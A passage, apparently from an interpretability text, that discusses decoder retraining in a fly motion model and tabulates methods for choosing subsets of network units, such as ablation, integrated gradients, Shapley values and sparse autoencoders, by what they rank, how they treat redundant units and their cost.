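A set can also fail Dhawan's test because the decoder receives unfamiliar input. The fly model's decoder reads 34 cell types, and silencing most of them changes its input drastically, even if the remaining cells still signal the motion correctly. Training a new decoder on the remaining cells could show whether they still carry the motion information.

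The table compares the methods for choosing *k* of *n* units. A pass means one run of all the images through the network.

| Method | What it ranks | Does it intervene? | Treatment of redundant units | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward selection with a new readout | Gain from adding a unit to those already chosen | No | Usually takes one copy and leaves the others | 1 pass, then up to *kn* readout fits |
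| Single-unit ablation | Loss when one unit is missing | Yes | Gives every copy a low score | *n* + 1 passes |
| Gradient times activation | Estimated loss when one unit is missing | No | Usually gives every copy a low score | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the effect of replacing all units | Runs the network at intermediate activations | Divides the score among copies | About 20 forward and backward passes |
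| Neuron Shapley values | Average gain over many sets | Yes | Divides the score equally among exact copies | Up to *n* passes per random order, for many orders |
| Trained mask | Returns a set, chosen jointly | Yes, during training | Keeps one copy or several, depending on the penalty | 1 training run per task |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Learned directions, using any other method | Only if the experimenter removes features | Can combine copies into one feature | 1 training run, plus the cost of ranking |
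| CLIP unit and head pairs | Size of each pair's contribution to the output | Only to test the ranking | Scores each copy separately | 1 pass |
| Greedy selection scored by intervention | Gain from adding a part while the rest is silenced | Yes | May need several copies if later layers rely on their combined strength | Up to *kn* passes |
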